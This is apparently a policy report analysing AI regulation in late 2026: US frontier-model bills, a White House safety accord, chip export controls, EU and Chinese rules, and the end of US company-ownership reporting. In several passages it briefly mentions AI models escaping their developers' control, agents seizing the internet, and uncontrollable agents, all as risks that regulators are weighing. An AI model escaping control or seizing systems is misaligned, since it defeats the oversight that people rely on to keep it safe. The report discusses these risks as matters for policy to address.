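On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trump dismissed the idea two days later, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Later that month, though, he signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which he called "morally binding". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst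 harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and consisting largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits.

The White House then created a Super Intelligence Force, which has set deadlines of December 31 and January 31. Frontier developers must hire external safety auditors by the December deadline, Hashim and colleagues report. The deadlines do not change the accord's legal status, though they make it look more like a regulation. A company that has no auditor on January 1 will have broken a promise to the president, and whether it faces consequences depends on how he decides to use his other powers, such as export controls and federal contracts.

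Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, objected that companies under competitive pressure would not keep such promises. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he points to "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, in which any company that puts safety first risks falling behind. This is the two-state game from the last section with companies in place of states, and an accord with no penalty for breaking it barely changes the payoffs. The accord could still help if auditors exposed cheating, but they would have to publish their findings or at least share them.

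### What the bills would do

By early December members of Congress had proposed several ways to replace this arrangement with law. Hashim and colleagues single out three as serious: Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3; the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with a draft Anthropic circulated in October and with a plan by Representative Pramila Jayapal to charter AI companies the way the government charters national banks.

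| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval every release of an advanced model needs | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Stronger ones survive |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, if the model is dangerous | Stronger ones survive |
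| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request | Federal law overrides some |
| National AI Charter Act | Government testing facilities | The government, whose approval high-risk systems need | State attorneys general advise the federal charter authority |

Only MONITOR and Jayapal's plan clearly require licensing. If the regulator does nothing, perhaps because it is short of staff or undecided, MONITOR keeps the model from being released. Anthropic's draft allows release unless the Commerce Department wins in court. SAFE falls between MONITOR and Anthropic's draft. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but Hashim and colleagues describe only MONITOR as a full licensing regime.

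The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release. This would turn the 30-day access in Trump's order into a legal duty. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the public bears the risk of a slow review, whereas under MONITOR the developer does.

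#### Who tests

SAFE relies on the government's own evaluators, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing. The case for using them is that the government may not have enough testers either. Outside evaluators' independence depends partly on who pays them. CNA reports that Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If the developer also chose them, an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

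SAFE would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so a check only at release would have come too late to prevent it. SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, which would give them a reason to be careful even where the evaluators missed something.

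#### Who can block a release, and on what grounds

The July version of FRONTIER let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers that spend more have heavier duties. The bill text from her office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

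Anthropic's draft has the same two figures but gives the government less power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only that department could act, and it would have to ask a judge. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The law firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on this scale. This suggests that the government could seldom use the power, though it might have applied in some past cases, since the test is whether a harm is foreseeable and imminent.

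Critics attacked the draft as soon as it leaked. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi accused the company of worrying more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Charlie Bullock, whose essay on the June package is mentioned above, thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules. He also gave the best argument for keeping those powers weak, which is that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had practical reasons to want a judge involved after the Pentagon ban and the export controls.

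Amodei proposed further measures on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline included risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. He still rejected a pause. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed.

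Anthropic's conduct only partly fits the prediction about client politics. It asked for regulation, but its framework would exempt small competitors rather than shut them out. The framework covers only developers of very large models, and only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. In October, Anthropic sought protection from the regulator and from the states. There is less evidence about the other large developers. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's outlet that these developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits, neither of which is a licence.

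#### Licensing the company

Jayapal's plan goes much further than the others because it would license companies as well as models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. No company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and companies would have to give board seats to a union representative, a technical safety specialist and a public-interest advocate.

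This is the only one of these plans that could directly require small firms to get federal approval before opening, but it does not define "AI company". If a business that uses AI to test its clients' software counts as one, the two founders would need a federal charter before they could open. If only businesses that train models count, the plan would hardly affect them. Jayapal released it on October 1 as a framework and has not introduced it as a bill, so it is better evidence of what some Democrats want than of what Congress might pass.

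#### When the duties would start

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main duties would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay looks worse given Amodei's warning in September 2026 that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in as little as six months to a year. His estimate may well be wrong, but anyone who takes it seriously will find SAFE's timetable too slow. The Kill Switch Act would move faster, with rules due 90 days after enactment.

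A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, so a shorter deadline could produce a check that is required but not carried out. Giving the government emergency powers first and adding routine testing later is a reasonable compromise if officials can recognise an emergency without the testing.

### The states already have laws

While Congress debates, the only American laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three, in California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of the three requires a licence, so a developer that publishes its safety plan and reports its incidents may release a model without seeking approval.

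They have still shaped the federal debate. Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's laws, including the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. California is still working out how to apply its statute, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

Attempts to override state laws have weakened within months. In June, Obernolte and Trahan drafted a package that would have overridden state rules on how developers build models. The override would have lasted three years, and Bullock thought it made an otherwise good proposal harmful on balance. The July version of FRONTIER barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan's office said that a new version would override only weaker state laws, creating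 "a federal floor". By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The change left the FRONTIER Act without a Republican sponsor, because Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version. SAFE is now the only one of the three bills that has one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would override state AI laws. A deal that gives the federal government a veto over models and stops states from regulating AI is therefore still possible.

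### Voters, money and the veto

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This is only limited evidence of support for licensing, because the question combined AI with data centres, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about whether the NSA should test models.

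In September an AP-NORC survey that asked more directly about AI found that 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites a similar figure of 67%, with 2% saying development was too slow. It adds that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing to the Democrats. These results make it risky for a politician to oppose all rules, but they do not show that voters would prefer licensing to audits, or would keep supporting licensing if it took away a product they liked.

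Campaign spending reflects how much the industry and its critics think is at stake, but it is little evidence of what voters want. Rival political groups now raise money for and against stricter AI rules, and Hashim and colleagues expect their spending in the 2028 presidential race to far exceed their midterm spending. Callander warned of this growth in political power when he advised governments to act early. Even so, in 2026 members of both parties proposed stricter bills after the vote than before it. Some business money also supports regulation. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and for government power to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk.

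The main obstacle is the president, who can veto a bill. Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so if every Democrat supports it, four Republicans must join them. That looks possible, since Wiblin counts Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the leaders of the push for AI rules. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. A united Democratic Party would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to vote for the override, even though the president has called the main fear about AI a hoax. Wiblin thinks this would be hard at today's level of concern, or would require weakening the rules until they were not much use.

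He expects narrower measures to have a better chance of passing, such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting and perhaps kill switches, and some might win supermajorities. Congress could also attach AI provisions to must-pass bills, which are hard for a president to veto. Lieu wants his Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends. None of these measures would make developers wait for permission. Democrats disagree about how to proceed. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction, and AP found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill.

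The veto protects the president's discretion as well as the industry. A licensing law such as MONITOR would bind officials to a procedure, and a developer they turned down could probably sue. At present, the White House can ask for a name to come off a partner list without giving a reason, and it can stop asking at any time. If public alarm fades, the government could relax this control without repealing anything, and few people outside the companies would notice because it has never published the rules.

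## Does rivalry between states loosen the gates?

On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department began to restrict how Chinese companies rent American AI chips outside China. The rentals were worth billions of dollars to Nvidia and had grown in Southeast Asia because existing export controls did not seem to cover them there. The government could have relaxed those controls and let Nvidia sell to China directly, but it extended them to the rentals instead. This newest American export rule is hard to square with the argument, often made by opponents of AI rules, that a country which restrains its own companies hands the lead to a rival.

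### How the remote-access rule works

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute through overseas rental and another 7% through smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates its H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200 chips are enough to cross the threshold, less than half the number of H100s needed. Unless the department raises the threshold, fewer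 chips of each new generation will fit under it. An operator cannot avoid the requirement by spreading the work over several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

The rule covers a company if it, or the parent company at the top of its group, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. This includes a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. According to Katten, the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or supplies it with models. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social networks do, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement.

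Chips that are already abroad can need a licence too. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting to a Chinese developer above the threshold, it needs a licence even if another company imported the chips. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the threat that those who carry on without a licence "may face future export restrictions". An operator that needs new chips every year or two will take this seriously, but one that bought its chips for a single Chinese client may not.

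The data centre's customer checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, and the chip seller must be able to show the results to the Commerce Department. So the seller has to judge how well the data centre has checked customers the seller never meets.

The rule also adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. The department considers these countries likely routes for diverting chips to China. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report each month what they shipped and to whom.

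### From a worldwide licence to a list of suspects

The same rule repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. Many other countries would have had a national cap. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, needed no licence. The rule also controlled exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced models whose makers kept them private.

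The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) records the Commerce Department's warning during that period that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies raised a red flag for military use. However, a warning of that kind leaves the seller to judge how serious the risk is.

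The United States replaced a check on nearly everyone with a stricter check on the customers it distrusts most, so the gate loosened or tightened depending on where the buyer is. A company in Poland or India, which the Diffusion Rule would have put under a cap, can now buy without one. A Malaysian company is worse off than it was in October 2026. For a Chinese company renting abroad, the new threshold is less than half the size of a small order under the old rule.

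A scandal probably explains the timing better than rivalry does, since the rivalry was just as intense in 2025, when the department did nothing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) says he left after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, argued that the controversy drove the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Although he served a president of the other party, the dates support his account. They also fit the usual pattern of a focusing event, since the rule came out days before President Trump was due to meet Xi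 Jinping, when a new restriction was diplomatically awkward.

### The weak point in law

The department's authority is strongest over the sale of a chip. Export law has long let it forbid a shipment when the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the new rule mostly takes that form. Its authority is much weaker over a Thai company that already owns its chips and rents out time on them. The department earlier advised that the rules did not cover such services, but it now treats the start of a prohibited rental as a "transfer" of the chips within the country, even though no one has moved or sold them.

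WilmerHale also points out that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence within 90 days but doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which the department had backed. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law and lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A court could therefore strike down the duties on data centres but leave those on chip sellers in place. Data centres with large Chinese clients would then still find it hard to expand, but those that already have enough chips would be protected.

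### The cloud identity rule that never arrived

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering far more customers. It would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the beneficial owners of corporate customers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check would have applied to rentals of any size, even one chip rented for an afternoon by a student in Lagos.

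The academic case for such checks was more selective. Egan and Heim, who proposed KYC for compute providers in 2023, wanted a threshold high enough to spare developers far from the frontier, with the government adjusting it as technology changed. They thought that controlling access to compute could be more precise than controlling chip sales. A chip ban treats harmless and dangerous buyers alike, whereas a cloud provider can limit how much compute each customer gets. They also hoped the government could use records of large training runs to detect sudden advances in capability early. The 2026 rule borrows their threshold but leaves out most of the early warning, because it mainly covers where customers come from rather than what they are building.

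The 2024 proposal seems to have lapsed. Its reporting duty came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term, so his administration could have completed them, but it does not appear to have done so. Cloud companies had objected to the cost and to the risk that foreign customers would choose a foreign provider, which is the usual argument from competition. The proposal is this section's best American example of rivalry, or at least the fear of it, helping to block a new check.

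Neither measure would do much about a small actor inside the United States. The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, though a provider would have needed some way to establish that the others were American. Having an American company is alone enough to put our two founders outside the 2026 rule. They also rent far too little to reach its threshold. A server with eight H100s, which can run many open-weight models, comes to about 127,000 TPP, or 1% of that threshold. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review notes. A Chinese company that may no longer rent 800 H100s in Johor without a licence could therefore still rent them in Virginia, as far as this rule is concerned.

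### Chips for sale, and an ownership check for trade

American policy has also loosened in some respects. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reports that Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese companies if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A January 2026 regulation put this into effect. The H200 is from an older generation than Nvidia's best chips, but months earlier the administration had banned the much weaker H20.

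Few chips have moved as a result. None of the ten approved buyers had received an H200 by mid-May. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to the country's effort to build its own chips. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

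Those figures support both sides of the argument over selling. Trump says the Chinese will "make them themselves" if America does not sell them chips, in which case a strict gate costs Nvidia money and speeds up a competitor. But China has held back from buying even with the gate partly open, which suggests that it would have built its own chips anyway. Trump does not seem to have settled on a policy. After the Shenzhen summit, he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the same week, he suggested that Nvidia's current Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

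The clearest case of a government loosening a check in dealings with a rival involves company ownership. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Before this Affiliates Rule, a listed company could set up an unlisted subsidiary and order through it. The department suspended the rule about six weeks later, after trade talks with China (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The government traded the check for concessions elsewhere, though nobody had shown that it was useless or too expensive.

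Washington and Beijing were bargaining, and export controls were one of the things they had to offer. The theory of regulatory competition does not describe this, because in the two-state game a state relaxes its gate to attract business from the other. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. A gate used this way may tighten or loosen for reasons unrelated to the danger it was built to stop. The remote-access rule upset the understanding in November, and China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures". But Xi welcomed Trump warmly that week, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* found Beijing still trying to protect the truce.

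Trump's statements are the most direct evidence that rivalry holds back domestic rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said in September that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes", and that others wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he had asked American companies not to slow down, for the same reason. These reasons for refusing a slowdown would apply to almost any licensing law. Yet his administration had already restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, despite some harm to a leading American developer, so it evidently does not think that staying ahead of China rules out every gate at home.

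### Europe postponed one set of duties and kept another

The European Union does not lead in frontier AI, and European companies often blame its rules. Its AI Act places heavy duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. The maker must manage risks, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before selling the product. These duties were to start on August 2, 2026 for most of these systems, and a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

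The postponement loosened a gate that small firms would have met. Two people in Lisbon who use AI to build and sell a CV-screening tool, for example, can sell it for sixteen more months without an assessment. One would expect this kind of quiet loosening after public attention has moved on, although the EU did it openly and by ordinary legislation.

Competitiveness was part of the motive for delaying the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked Brussels to pause the Act for two years, arguing that it put Europe's place in the AI race at risk. The European Commission also had a practical reason. Companies could not easily show that they complied because the technical standards for doing so were late.

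The rules the EU left unchanged help to separate the two motives. The companies had also asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most in a race with America and China, but the EU did not grant it. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act before the US Congress.

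A developer must notify the Commission of such a model but need not wait for approval, so the rules do not amount to a licence. They are still much stronger than anything in American federal law. But the powers are new, and the Commission could go years without using them. If it never orders a developer to do something the developer opposes, the case that Europe held firm will look weaker than it does now.

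The Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based, so European firms cannot escape it by moving. This removes much of the pressure that is supposed to drive a race to the bottom, but the fear remains that AI companies will start elsewhere or release their products in Europe last.

### China checks services before the public can use them

China is trying to catch up in AI but has kept its domestic gates, which suggests that rivalry does not force states to drop them. Since August 2023 it has required providers of public generative AI services that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024. A small firm that builds its product on a model someone else has already filed can use a lighter local registration, so the state still knows about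 the firm but examines it less closely.

China's system is closer to licensing than anything in force in the United States or the EU, because in practice a company waits for the regulator before it launches. It has not stopped Chinese developers from becoming the Americans' closest competitors, partly because the rules cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and products that the domestic public cannot use. Developers may train what they like, and they face a different, looser regime when they serve foreigners.

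China's content rules require AI outputs to respect "core socialist values", which shows that the gate is mainly meant to prevent political criticism. The government regards a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party as a domestic harm, and it will accept some commercial losses to prevent that whatever the United States does.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Two states that would both prefer strict gates can escape a race by making a deal, and the United States and China have begun to talk. China's commerce ministry says the two held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Further talks are meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet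 quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

According to Bessent, the leaders agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or when they would apply. A day earlier, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported a different message. According to unnamed people cited in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, the incident channel was still not working in the middle of the month, and officials were relying on direct contact instead.

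Nothing in the US-China dialogue so far commits either country to check anyone, but its subject matter is more promising. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said he wants the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, and he named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors among them. On most AI questions, each government suspects that a limit would help the other. But a criminal group that uses AI to attack hospitals or banks threatens both, and neither gains an advantage by leaving it alone. If the dialogue ever produces shared checks, they are more likely to apply to small private actors than to the two countries' own laboratories.

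### Open-weight models

If the United States required every AI developer to verify its customers, someone who failed the check could still download an open-weight model from a company in another country. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the strongest such models. No government can recall the files once they are public, and a user can retrain a model to remove many of its refusals. Even the Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious American control on models so far, applied only to weights that their developers had kept private.

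How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to eight months. On those figures, a gate around a closed model released in January would lose much of its effect between April and September. Both estimates are for general capability, and the lag may be longer for a skill such as hacking, where the strongest companies now withhold their best models. The lag could also change quickly if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their models.

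A delay of a few months still helps if defenders use the time. The June restrictions and the partner lists for cyber models make sense on that basis, since a hospital or software company that gets the model first can fix weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker has an equivalent model. A delay does far less against dangers that nobody can fix in six months, such as cheap and convincing fraud.

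This also limits how much a country's own strictness protects it. In the two-state game, a government could at least prevent the harm that its own lax gate let through. With open weights, the strictest and laxest countries face much the same models a few months later, which strengthens the argument for matching a rival's laxity.

The remote-access rule may have the opposite effect. Several Chinese developers that publish their weights train on rented chips. The day after the rule came out, shares in two of them, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, apparently because investors expected the developers to have more trouble training their next models. If they are right, the rule could delay models that small American users would download, even though it does not apply to those users. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose at the same time, which suggests that investors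 also expected Chinese chips to fill some of the gap.

### Who the gates now face

In the case of chips, business did move to places with laxer rules, as the theory of competition between states predicts, but the American government responded by tightening. It could do so because its export law applies to American technology anywhere in the world. Malaysia can offer cheap land and a relaxed regulator, but it still needs Nvidia's chips. A government that controls something everyone needs does not have to match the laxest jurisdiction's rules, but few governments have that kind of control.

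Rivalry has loosened some controls. It made the Affiliates Rule negotiable, strengthened the companies that wanted Europe's high-risk duties delayed, and gives an American president a ready argument against licensing. But China keeps its filing system, the EU gained its enforcement powers on schedule, and Washington imposed new controls in the week of a summit, so competition does not always force governments to relax. On this evidence, rivalry more often shifts controls toward foreigners than loosens them for everyone. If Congress abandoned the frontier-model bills because of China, or the EU suspended its powers over general-purpose models, that would count heavily against this conclusion.

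A gate aimed at foreigners also affects everyone else, because the gatekeeper has to question all its customers to find out which are foreign. Once a data centre in Malaysia records who owns each customer, a government that also wanted to check small domestic firms would find much of the work already done.

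## Are checks on company owners and bank customers getting stricter?

In August 2026, the United States permanently stopped asking companies formed on its own soil who owned them. Three months later, it began pressing foreign data centres to find out who owned their customers. Europe has mostly made its checks stricter. Britain now makes company directors prove who they are, and from July 2027 banks across the European Union will have to recheck their customers on a common timetable. These checks affect far more small organisations than export licensing does, because nearly all of them register a company and open a bank account, while few will ever need an export licence. AI has had very little to do with the changes governments have made to either kind of check.

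### What American companies had to report

The Corporate Transparency Act became law on January 1, 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Congress wanted to end the anonymity that most states allow when they register a company. The Act made companies report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the anti-money-laundering rules. Beneficial owners were people who held at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. For each one, the company had to provide a name, date of birth, address and image of an identity document. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), which implemented the Act, also required the names of the people who filed the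 papers to create the company. FinCEN's database was never open to the public.

The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, largely because other federal or state rules already covered them, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. One exemption was for large companies, defined as those with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States and more than $5 million in annual sales. A firm that used AI in place of staff could have sold far more than that and still not qualified, because it had too few employees. So the Act would have covered many AI-empowered firms, although its drafters were thinking about shell companies.

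The two founders with the security-testing business would have found their first ownership report easy. FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple ownership structure would need 90 minutes and spend about $82 on its first report, while one with a complex structure would need nearly 11 hours and spend about $2,600.

### Why the Treasury dropped the requirement

Reporting began in January 2024, and companies that already existed had until January 1, 2025 to file. In December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, and another issued a similar order in January. The last nationwide order ended on February 18, 2025. Twelve days later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies.

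That March, an interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, and the final rule of August 11, 2026 made the exemption permanent. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they may leave out any owner who is American.

The Corporate Transparency Act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies only after finding that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" against crime. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary must agree in writing, and both did. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) justifies exempting domestic companies on the grounds that most are honest small businesses, that foreign companies carry more risk, and that banks already ask corporate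 customers who owns them. Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* quotes the Treasury's admission that it had been "inadequately appreciative of business burden". In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called the rule "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". Neither the interim rule nor the announcement gives AI as a reason.

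The reporting duty was a real burden, at least in total. Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* gives FinCEN's estimate that the duty covered about 32.6 million entities. FinCEN had also estimated that their first reports would cost $21.7 billion, or about $666 each, with complex companies pulling up the average. It expected the exemption to save companies about $9 billion a year. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, claimed savings of more than $128 billion, an amount that would take about fourteen years to reach at FinCEN's rate.

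Nobody had a comparable figure for what the reports were worth. FinCEN acknowledged in 2025 that it had not yet been able to estimate the value of the lost information to investigators, so it weighed a rough estimate of the cost against a guess about the benefit. The lack of a figure also weakened the case for imposing the duty in 2022, so it doesn't prove that the reversal was wrong. The costs hardly changed between the two decisions, but a new president ordered agencies to reduce regulation, and the Treasury gave those costs more weight.

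### What the critics say

The exemption depends on where the owners formed the company, not on their nationality. Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026) notes that it covers American companies that foreigners ultimately own or control. If a Russian businessman forms a company in Cyprus and registers it in Delaware to trade in the United States, the company must report him as its owner, but if he forms it in Delaware, it reports nothing. CREW (2025), a government watchdog group, asked how the authorities could tell, without collecting ownership information, that a domestic company was not a shell for foreign interests. That question is harder to answer because the Treasury itself argues that foreigners are the greater risk.

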